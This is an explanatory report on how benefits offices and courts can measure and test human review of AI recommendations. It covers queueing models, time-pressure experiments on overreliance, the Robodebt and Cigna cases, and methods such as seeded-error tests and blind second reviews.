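Two offices can have the same average review time and very different queues. In the first, every claim takes exactly 20 minutes. In the second, 19 claims in 20 take 12 minutes, and the twentieth has a 125-page file that the official must read in full, which takes 172. The average is again 20. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI drafts with a more general formula that allows for this difference. Adding the review itself to the wait gives:

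W = t + t × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + v) / 2

The new term *v* measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average. Setting *v* to 1 gives the simpler formula. *v* is 0 in the first office and about 3 in the second. For one official at 80% utilisation, a claim spends 60 minutes in the system in the first office and 182 minutes in the second.

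In the second office, 20 claims take 400 minutes, but a quota of 12 minutes a claim would allow only 240, even though it is long enough for 19 of them. To meet the quota, the official would have to save 160 minutes by rushing the long file or taking time from the others. A department should use the average time per claim to decide how many officials it needs, because the average determines the total minutes, but it should not limit any one claim to the average.

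Averages across offices can mislead in the same way. The National Center for State Courts' *Workload Assessment Study for Indiana Trial Court Judicial Officers* (2024) calculated that the state needed the equivalent of about 469 full-time judicial officers and had 499. Yet some counties were short by a combined total of almost 20 officers.

The 360 usable minutes are also an average, and perhaps an optimistic one. In the survey for the National Center for State Courts' *Michigan Trial Courts Judicial Weighted Caseload Study* (2025), 35% of judges named constant interruptions as an obstacle to doing their jobs well. If interruptions and fatigue take an hour a day from each benefits official, the time available falls from 12 minutes a claim to 10. If two of the twelve officials are also away, it falls to just over eight. Daily targets can also take up time when officials have to report their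 progress or search the queue for quick claims to meet them. Long files then tend to wait until late in the day, when officials are most tired.

### Turning an expected saving into a quota

An office can end up with 12 minutes a claim because it counted a time saving before anyone had measured it. Suppose the average file has 13 pages, although the claimant's has 40. Before the office had the software, officials spent 16 minutes reading the whole file and another 14 on the rule, the second source and the reasons. At 30 minutes a claim, the office needed 30 officials. In the supplier's trial, the software saved 18 minutes a claim, so the department cut the staff to 12 and raised each official's quota from 12 claims a day to 30.

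The trial measured how quickly officials could accept a recommendation but did not measure how long they took to check one. Checking takes 20 minutes, so the actual saving was ten minutes and the office needed 20 officials. The new quota includes eight of the 20 minutes of checking in the saving.

Correcting wrong decisions reduces the saving further. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded office only if the review time plus the expected time for corrections is less than the time for doing the work by hand. If 5% of decisions come back on appeal and each takes two hours to correct, the average claim takes six minutes longer, for a total of 26, and the saving shrinks to four minutes. If the office cuts the review to 12 minutes and 12% of decisions come back as a result, the total is again about 26. The shorter review then saves no staff time, though the office may not notice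 if another team handles appeals. Even this comparison favours the quota, because a claimant who gives up after a wrong refusal adds no staff time to the total.

Corrections also lengthen the queue because they are rare and slow. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, a task took an hour by hand. With AI, review took half an hour, and 15% of tasks also needed corrections, which averaged over two hours. The average time per task fell to 51 minutes, but tasks waited longer with AI unless the manual system would have been running at more than about 76% of capacity. To find out whether its software helps, a department should therefore record the spread of review and correction times as well as the average.

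### How to run a time study

American courts have a well-established way to measure workloads. In Indiana, a committee of judicial officers first tracked their own time for up to a day and adjusted the instructions for recording it. After training, 98% of the state's judicial officers recorded all their working time for four weeks, by type of case and activity. Analysts then divided the minutes spent on each type of case by the number of cases of that type filed. In an example from the National Center for State Courts, officers who spend 150,000 minutes on 250 cases spend an average of 600 minutes on each. Nobody has to follow a case from start to finish, because the four weeks cover different cases at different stages.

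Each type of case needs its own figure. In Michigan, the initial averages ranged from one minute for a civil traffic infraction to 1,020 minutes for a case in a family treatment court. A benefits department could sort its claims by file length, type of medical condition and whether the software had trouble reading any pages.

A time study measures how long people spend on a case, which may be less than they should. The National Center for State Courts therefore surveyed Michigan's judges about whether they had enough time and asked panels of experienced judges to review some of the figures. Business court judges, for example, had been giving their opinions orally or leaving the writing to staff because they had no time to write. The panel added 60 minutes to half of these cases, which raised the average from 236 minutes to 266. The risk of underestimating the time needed is greater in an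 office with a strict quota. If officials have 12 minutes a claim, they will record about 12 minutes, and the study will seem to show that 12 is enough.

The department therefore also needs to time officials working without a quota and with instructions to find errors. It could take 60 closed claims of different types and give experienced colleagues as much time as they want to settle the right answer to each. Some of the AI's recommendations should be wrong, but the sample also has to include correct ones, since these can take longer to check. The officials being timed know that some are wrong but not how many, and they work with their usual screens. An observer notes when they find an error and when they are ready to sign.

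The time needed is how long it takes for nearly all competent officials to reach the right answer. If five out of ten have found the missed page after 12 minutes and nine after 20, the department should allow at least 20 minutes. This estimate may be too low for ordinary work, since people who expect errors look for them more actively. It may also be too high if officials are unusually cautious with an observer present. Comparing the estimate with the times from the four-week study shows roughly how much checking the quota has prevented.

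*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar comparison between what reviewers catch at their normal workload and what an assessment with enough time finds. It also advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers. The National Center for State Courts advises repeating a full study every five to seven years. A benefits office should also repeat it whenever the software or the screen changes, since either can change how long a check takes.

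### Discretion as a limited budget

Officials can also run short of opportunities to override. An override may need a supervisor's approval or a place in a scarce programme, and an official who overrides often may attract scrutiny. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a series of cases. In each case, the official sees how much an override would improve the outcome and either uses one or saves it for later. The best strategy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override:

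threshold = V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

V is the total benefit the official can expect from the *n* cases still to come, with *k* or *k* − 1 overrides left. Suppose the official has one override and two claims left. An override gains nothing on half of all claims and an average of 10 points on the other half. Saving the override for the last claim is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the official should use it on the first claim only if it gains at least 5 points there. With more claims to come, the threshold would be higher.

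Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change how often the official overrides, because the threshold would rise by the same factor. The distribution of the gains does matter. The official benefits from saving overrides for a few cases if they gain far more than the rest, but may as well use overrides early if the gains are similar.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithmic recommendations, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from the placements and counted departures from it. The odds that caseworkers sent someone to a shelter against the rule were about 5% lower for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any departure from the rule were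 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. These results fit the model, but there are other possible explanations. Caseworkers might respond to free places without saving overrides for later, and weekend staffing could leave more unusual cases for Monday.

The model suits housing better than disability benefits. A place that goes to one household is no longer available to another, but a claimant who cannot walk 50 metres qualifies for the benefit no matter how many overrides the official has used that week. An office that limits overrides, whether by rule or by disapproval, restricts how many wrong recommendations its officials can correct, and it should remove the limit.

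Minutes really are scarce, so the idea of a budget applies to them more naturally. But officials in the model see the gain before they decide, whereas a benefits official has to spend minutes to find out whether there is an error. A quick warning, such as a list of unread pages, helps the official decide where to spend the time. If all 360 claims got a first look of six minutes, the office would have 2,160 minutes left, enough to extend 154 reviews to the full 20 minutes. The other 206 claimants would depend on the first look and the warnings to catch any mistake.

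## What happens to review when time is short

An official who has 12 minutes for a 20-minute review must leave something out. The claimant may lose nothing if the official skips the second source in a claim that nobody disputes, but she loses the benefit if the official accepts the refusal without opening page 31. Researchers have studied time pressure by varying how long people have to judge an AI's advice. Most of the participants were online volunteers and none of them worked on case files, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

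### Experiments that vary the time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 students first, and the researchers told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. They then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. The workers rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

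Each extra second raised the rejection rate by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so 15 extra seconds might raise it by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. Participants had to wait until the time ran out before they could move on, so unlike an official with a queue, they gained nothing by answering early.

In a second experiment, with 479 workers, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people do better if they spend a fixed amount of time mainly on doubtful cases. They withheld three of the ten facts from the AI, much as the benefit software could not read page 31. All the groups that saw the AI's predictions had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. Two of these groups got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of the two was also told how confident the AI was. Overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in every group. But when the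 AI was wrong and had low confidence, the group that knew its confidence was right 43.8% of the time, compared with between 36% and 38% for the other three AI groups.

A fifth group worked without the AI and was right about 61.8% of those same students. The group that got extra time for doubtful cases but no confidence level was right about only 37.5%, although both groups had 25 seconds for each of these students. With equal time and the same facts, people did far worse if they had seen a wrong prediction. This is more worrying for casework than the effect of time pressure, because it suggests that an official with enough time to decide a claim alone may still not have enough to recover from a bad recommendation.

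In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some aliens had a best medicine, worth one point, and a second-best one, worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60%, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason. Some participants saw its recommendation at the start, while others answered first and could then change their answer. Half the participants also saw two clocks, one for the whole 20-minute session and one for the suggested 60 seconds per puzzle.

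| Help from the AI | Clocks | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Recommendation first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Recommendation first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants followed. When the recommendation came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, yet the average score hardly changed. A manager who looked only at scores would have concluded that people could do the work nearly as well in almost half the time. The score held steady partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point, but a claimant who is wrongly refused gets nothing.

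In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Overreliance on recommendations shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, not a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked against the clock, they kept up their fast pace after it disappeared. If officials behave the same way, a department that relaxes its quota can't count on careful review returning right away.

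Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI's suggestion. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial and counting tasks before seeing an AI's suggestion. They separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of limiting time for the first answer depended on the task.

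This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, but their participants saw the AI's answer before forming their own and, with little time, stayed close to it. Cao and colleagues' participants answered first and, with little time, stayed close to their own answer. Hurried people may keep whichever answer they had first. Neither experiment tested this directly, but the results of the alien puzzles fit this explanation. The clocks raised overreliance by 18 points when the recommendation came first and by 8 when participants answered first. Answering first took longer, though, at 55 seconds a puzzle instead of 41.

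The best evidence on professionals comes from pathology. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second timer ran for half of the images. The AI, a real model, was accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

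Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, apparently analysed the same sessions. They counted how often an expert's estimate moved from the right side of a threshold used in genetic testing to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI figure. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, or roughly 40 out of 560. These errors were no more common with the timer, but they were larger. The AI still made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the timer's harm. More experienced experts relied on it less.

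Unlike officials reviewing a benefit claim, participants in all of these tasks had everything they needed on one screen and decided in a minute or two at most. In a 40-page file, the evidence against a recommendation may be on a page the official has not opened, so time pressure could do more harm than in the experiments. But officials also know their rules, see similar claims every day and may have to defend a decision on appeal, which could make them more careful than an online worker. The experiments give a department good reason to suspect that a 12-minute quota increases overreliance, but it would need to run a test with its own officials to find out by how much.

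### How a hurried review goes wrong

The simplest way to save time is to read less, but this can lead to worse decisions. In the alien experiment, the average score of participants without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the clocks were on. They had no recommendation to rely on, so they probably worked through the rules less thoroughly. In the invented claim, an official who reads three of the five suggested pages saves about two and a half minutes. They may weigh those three pages well and still refuse the claim because the specialist's report was on one of the other two.

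An official who reads everything can still be anchored, which means that they start from the recommendation and do not move far enough away from it. Rosbach and colleagues describe the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, then *w*, the weight given to the AI's estimate, is 0.5. On a closely related measure, the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. If the two estimates are 20 points apart, this increase moves the final answer by only about one point. A weight near 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. But an official who must either grant or refuse a benefit can't average the two views, so anchoring in casework would probably show up as a demand for stronger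 evidence to overturn the recommendation than to confirm it.

It is less clear whether hurried people skip the explanation. In the alien puzzles, overreliance rose under time pressure even though the AI's reason was easy to check, but the researchers did not record who had read the reason. In the pathology experiment, the image blurred after 7.5 of the ten seconds, so nobody could study the screen for long. For an official, the greater danger may be reading an explanation without checking it. A 100-word rationale takes about 25 seconds to read, while opening the pages it cites takes several minutes. An official who reads only the rationale can be persuaded by it without seeing the evidence that might contradict it.

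Officials may also look only for confirmation. Someone who already doubts a claim and then sees "refuse" on the screen can easily mistake the agreement for a check. Rosbach and colleagues looked at images that experts had misjudged on their own. When the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's own had 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The exact weights for the close estimates are somewhat uncertain, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers someone relied on.

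The researchers had expected the timer to strengthen this pattern, but it seemed to weaken it. Under time pressure the experts relied on the AI more overall, and it mattered less whether the AI agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time, and another in which time pressure made no significant difference to software testers. More time may therefore do little to help an official who only wants support for an existing view.

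Disagreeing with the software can also take longer than agreeing with it. Suppose an override in the invented office requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, which add ten minutes. An official who has 30 claims a day at 12 minutes each has no spare time, so every override leaves about 20 seconds less for each of the other 29 claims. This gives an official who is unsure about a claim late in the day a reason to accept the recommendation.

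Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city may face this kind of pressure when they use Avola, a program of coded rules that helps them decide who is eligible for welfare. They have the final say, but quality-assurance staff check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) suggest that caseworkers who are short of time might avoid disagreeing with Avola because they would have to write a justification report. The paper also suggests that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems merely to apply the law. Its recommendation can still be wrong if, for instance, the population register holds out-of-date information about the claimant.

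These are plausible risks, not findings about what caseworkers do. None of the study's eight participants was a caseworker. They worked on algorithm policy or product management for the city, an ombudsman or civil society organisations. The city's own records would not show whether these risks occur in practice either. On an official assessment form, the answer to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If quality-assurance staff check only the cases where a caseworker departed from the recommendation, they will miss those where a caseworker accepted a wrong one.

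### Volume and speed in practice

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a rise in volume can remove the most important step of a review. Before the scheme, compliance officers individually examined mismatches between tax records and reported income, and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated scheme at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so returning to slower checks would have left a shortfall.

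The Robodebt scheme could work at that speed because it stopped collecting payslips and spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without earning anything. The software would assign A$1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 for which the person had truthfully reported none, and would calculate a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

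Relaxing the management targets that the EDPS describes would not have solved this. An officer with an extra hour and only the annual figure could not have worked out what the person earned in a particular fortnight. The officer needed the payslips, which were slow to collect. Time and information are hard to separate in a case like this, because the department saved time by not collecting the payslips.

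Under Nevada's plan, referees would review AI-drafted appeal rulings in five minutes. At an average reading speed, that is enough time for about 1,200 words. A one-hour hearing at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 38 minutes to read. A referee who held the hearing that morning may remember enough to notice that the draft leaves out a witness. After three weeks and dozens of other hearings, the same referee would mostly be checking whether the draft reads well. Five minutes was the state's expectation, so it is evidence of what the planners thought a review involved rather than how long referees actually spend.

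In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is long enough to read about five words. A system called PxDx compared the treatment on each request with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it justified, and passed the mismatches to doctors to sign the refusals. Doctors could sign them in batches, so the average does not mean that anyone looked at each request for 1.2 seconds.

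Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Those points matter for how much harm the system did, although a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still get the bill. They do not show that a doctor considered the patient's file. Patients sued in California in 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised them a doctor's judgement. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

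The comparison with Cigna is useful because PxDx required a doctor's signature on every refusal. If a benefits office can show only that an official signed each decision, its evidence of review is no better than Cigna's. The comparison is limited because a health insurer works under different law from a public body, and a mismatch between two codes is simpler than a disability claim.

### When more time would not help

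Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and to the same advice from a human expert, and found no general automation bias, or special deference to the machine. In the second study, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's group, which the researchers call selective adherence. This effect was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's.

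The civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold in another country, or in the same offices ten years later.

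These findings are compatible with the experiments on time, because neither Rastogi and colleagues nor Swaroop and colleagues compared the AI with a human adviser. Their results therefore can't establish automation bias, which means accepting advice because a machine gave it. Participants might have followed a hurried colleague's wrong answer just as often. The claimant with the 20-metre limit is no better off if the official would have signed anything already filled in than if the official trusts software in particular, but the difference affects which remedy would work. A course on the dangers of automation will not help much if the official's problem is the quota, nor will more time per case if the official checks recommendations carefully only when they favour one group of claimants.

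An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that knowing what is wrong with a system can change little. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back. Some professionals decided alone. Others got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

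The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. Participants could choose either applicant. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because some participants overrode the AI to suit their own preferences.

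The experiment did not vary the time, so it cannot show what a longer review would have achieved. But many participants did not reject discriminatory recommendations, even though they had the information and authority to do so. Money may be part of the reason, since the researchers paid participants according to how well the applicant they chose had performed. Someone who believed the generic AI was better at picking strong performers had a financial motive to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official who knows managers want fewer awards is in a similar position.

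The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the research, recommends providing this guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In the benefits office, the guidance might include a rule that officials must not follow a recommendation to refuse when a specialist's finding meets the 50-metre test, unless later evidence contradicts that finding. An official who has read page 31 would then know what to do, and could cite the rule if a manager objected.

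## Testing whether officials have understood

A rule about specialist findings helps only if officials notice those findings in the file. The department cannot tell from 360 signatures a day how many officials would notice one, so it has to test them.

Few policies require agencies to test whether officials have understood a recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. He proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. An agency can get that evidence by testing its own officials on their usual files and screens.

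The table lists five tests, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | A pass in the invented claim | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask officials how confident they feel | "I understand the score" | Whether they do |
| Ask them to predict the output for a new file | The official expects "refuse" | Whether they would notice a wrong input |
| Ask which changed fact would reverse it | The official names specialist evidence | Whether they would look for it in the file |
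| Give them files with seeded errors at the normal pace | The official finds page 31 within 12 minutes | Whether they would find kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Have a second official decide without the recommendation | Both officials award the benefit | Whether both have made the same mistake |

### Confidence

A questionnaire is easy to run, but the answers mostly reflect how comfortable officials feel. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image-recognition software, participants rated their own understanding three times on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after the researchers explained the method and 3.8 after participants used it, but fell to 3.5 after they saw how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said the opposite.

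Officials rarely learn that a decision was wrong. A claimant who is wrongly refused may never appeal, so an official can stay confident for years. It is more useful to give officials a test with known answers and ask how sure they are about each file. If they are 90% sure on average but right about only 70% of the files, they are overconfident, and the department cannot rely on their confidence alone to decide which decisions need a second look.

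### Predicting the output and what would change it

In a prediction test, officials see the facts of a new claim and say what the system would recommend. On the three-fact scorecard, a claim with the assessor's finding but no medical letters scores 3 + 10 = 13 points, so the right answer is refusal. The marking has to allow for lucky guesses. If the system recommends refusal for 70% of the test files, someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 70% of the time. An official who is right 85% of the time is halfway between that score and a perfect one.

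Saying which changed fact would reverse the output is harder. In the 13-point claim, a specialist's letter alone would lower the total to 8, and a doctor's letter alone would lower it to 9. The software would still recommend refusal in either case, because its limit is 7. Only both letters, or a different finding by the assessor, would reverse the recommendation. An official who has only memorised that specialist evidence matters will get this wrong.

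In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants a list of rules that supposedly explained how software chose meals or medicines for aliens. Participants predicted the software's choice, checked whether a given choice fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one fact would change whether it fitted. The questions about a changed fact took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than the predictions, and participants got fewer of them right.

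Each extra line in an explanation added about one second to the time people took to use it, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people with a harder explanation could take longer, which an official with 12 minutes can't do. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. An earlier study with a similar design, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer. A department should therefore record both time and accuracy, and test its ordinary staff instead of those who did best in training.

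Participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to use mostly followed how long they had taken, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

Both kinds of question test knowledge of the system, but an official can have that knowledge and still miss mistakes, as in the Microsoft experiment on apartment prices. For example, an official might know exactly how specialist evidence affects the score and still wrongly accept the entry "none".

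### Seeded errors at the normal pace

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places in a test file to see whether the official finds it. To run such a test, the department could have 12 officials each review 25 closed claims on their usual screens, with the usual 12 minutes per claim. Each official would need five hours, which fits into one working day. The recommendation would be wrong in 60 of the 300 reviews and correct in the rest. As in the time study, experienced colleagues would settle the right answers beforehand.

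An error counts as found only if the official rejects the recommendation for the right reason. Someone who rejects the invented refusal because the assessor's tone seems harsh has reached the right outcome by luck.

Suppose the officials find 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. Another day's files would give a somewhat different figure, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, estimates the range of catch rates that fit the result:

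(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of seeded errors found (0.70), *n* is the number seeded (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is 57% to 80%. The department would need about 320 seeded errors to narrow it to about five points either side of 70%.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the 60 results as independent. Each official reviewed five of the errors, and a tired official may have missed several. If results from the same official have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 results carry as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to 53–83%.

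The average can also hide the result that matters most. Suppose officials found 18 of 20 wrongly applied rules, 16 of 20 invented facts, but only 8 of 20 missed documents among the 60 errors. The claimant's page 31 is a missed document, so the relevant catch rate for her is 40%, with an interval of 22% to 61%.

### Counting false alarms

An official who rejected every recommendation would catch all 60 errors, so the department also has to count false alarms, which are correct recommendations that officials reject. If officials reject 24 of the 240 correct recommendations, the false-alarm rate is 10%. Subtracting that from the 70% catch rate gives a score of 60 percentage points. Someone who rejected recommendations at random would score about zero, however many they rejected.

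Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, most overrides can be wrong, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones in most live systems. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, officials who performed as they did in the test would catch 14 of the 20 errors in 1,000 claims but also reject 98 of the 980 correct recommendations, so only one override in eight would be right.

The department should report false alarms about awards and refusals separately. An official who rejects a correct award leaves a disabled claimant without money, while one who rejects a correct refusal pays someone who does not qualify. Testers should also recheck every apparent false alarm, because the official may have found a real mistake that the experienced colleagues overlooked.

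### Isolating the effect of time

With a catch rate of 70%, officials miss 18 of the 60 errors. To find out how much of this is due to lack of time, the department can repeat the test with a second, equally difficult set of files and no time limit. If officials then find 54 of 60 errors, or 90%, the extra time has raised the catch rate by 20 points. If the reviews are independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about 6 to 34 points. The six errors that officials still miss need another remedy, such as better records or clearer guidance.

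The comparison isolates the effect of time only if everything else stays the same, including the screens, the instructions and the share of wrong recommendations. Half the officials should use one set of files at the normal pace and the other set without a time limit, and the other half should do the reverse, so that any gap in the results is not due to one set being easier. Half should also start without the limit, because participants in the alien puzzles kept working fast after their time limit was removed.

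False alarms, where officials reject a correct recommendation, also matter. If removing the time limit raises the share of errors officials catch by 20 percentage points but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, they may have become more suspicious rather than more discerning.

In the half of the test with no time limit, 25 files at 20 minutes each take an official almost a day and a half. But without that half, managers and officials can dispute whether every missed error was due to the officials or the quota.

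### Placing test cases near live ones

One in five recommendations was wrong in the test above. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary work, and the EDPS notes that people who seldom see failures become less vigilant. A test day will therefore tend to overstate the share of errors that officials normally catch.

Airports deal with this problem by testing staff during live screening. Threat Image Projection software adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out straight away whether they spotted them. A benefits office could similarly add fictional claims to the queue. If 12 officials each received one claim with a wrong recommendation and one with a correct recommendation every day, the office would have 60 tests of each kind in a week. These two claims would take 24 of each official's 360 minutes a day, and real claimants would wait longer.

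The office must never put a false recommendation into a real person's case. An official who misses a planted refusal could leave a claimant without income, whereas a screener who misses a fictional knife harms nobody. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, likewise consider it unethical to run a randomised trial of wrong scores on child-protection calls. Correcting the error at the end of the day is not a sufficient safeguard, because the person responsible may be ill or may miss it too.

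Fictional claims also need technical barriers. The payment and letter systems should automatically reject the reference numbers of these claims, and somebody outside the team should keep the list of numbers. The office has to keep the results out of its published statistics and any data it uses to retrain the model. If it builds the fictional claims from old files, it must remove or change anything that could identify the original claimants.

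Officials should know that the queue contains test claims, but not which ones. Secret testing would damage trust. Officials who fear a trap may also reject sound recommendations in real cases, so the office should watch for a rise in overrides after the tests begin. It should not use the results to rank individuals, because an official who finds three of five errors could have a true catch rate from 23% to 88%. Prompt feedback would help officials more than a ranking, and the EDPS cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

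The office also has a duty to act on the results. If officials in the test missed most of the documents that the software could not read, the office has reason to search for real claimants whose documents also went unread.

### A second official without the recommendation

Testers can plant only the errors they think of. To look for others, the office can give a sample of live cases to a second official, who decides each one without seeing the score, the proposal or any summary the software wrote. Unlike the reconstruction drill, which tests the record, this check tests the decision. The EDPS describes a version of it in which two people assess a case in parallel, neither knowing the other's view.

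Suppose the two officials disagree on 24 of 200 cases. Two careful officials may weigh the same evidence differently, so disagreement alone is not evidence against the software. If the recommendation had no influence, it should match each official's decision about equally often in those 24 cases. If it matches the official who saw it in 20 of them and the one who did not in only four, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven less than twice in a thousand samples.

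The software's influence may improve decisions, so a third, experienced official has to settle the 24 cases without knowing what the software recommended or which official had seen it. If the recommendation was wrong in eight of the 20 cases where the reviewing official sided with it, the office has found eight bad decisions in 200, or 4%, and can correct them before the letters go out. It won't find cases in which both officials made the same mistake, for instance because neither could read a scan.

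This method is the strongest of the five because it uses the system's real errors and real claims, and it puts no claimant at risk. It is slow, though, because at 64 minutes for a full reading, 200 cases take about 213 hours, nearly three days' work for the whole office. In a faster version, the reviewing official records a decision before seeing the software's, as the EDPS suggests for tasks that are not urgent. The office then counts how often officials switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But this changes how officials work, so it cannot show what happens when they see the recommendation first.

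### What live records can add

Between tests, the office has to rely on what its case system records.

| Record | Warning sign | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews shorter than the reading time | The official already knew the file |
| Overrides | Hardly any, or none from some teams | The system is accurate |
| Written reasons | Wording copied from the recommendation | The law requires standard phrases |
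| Documents opened | Nobody opened the specialist's report | The official had a paper copy |
| Appeals allowed | Many successes against accepted recommendations | Claimants sent new evidence |

Unopened documents are the most informative of these, because an official cannot read a page on the screen without opening it. Opening a page does not show that the official read it, and long review times are also weaker evidence. Copied wording is hard to interpret on its own, but it is more worrying when it repeats a mistake, such as the robot panels in Kémy Adé's refusal.

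Appeals reveal real errors, but only among people who appeal. If 100 of 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 40 win, the office still knows very little about the other 900. Almost nobody appeals against a mistaken award. Appeals also take months, so the results may relate to software that the office has since replaced.

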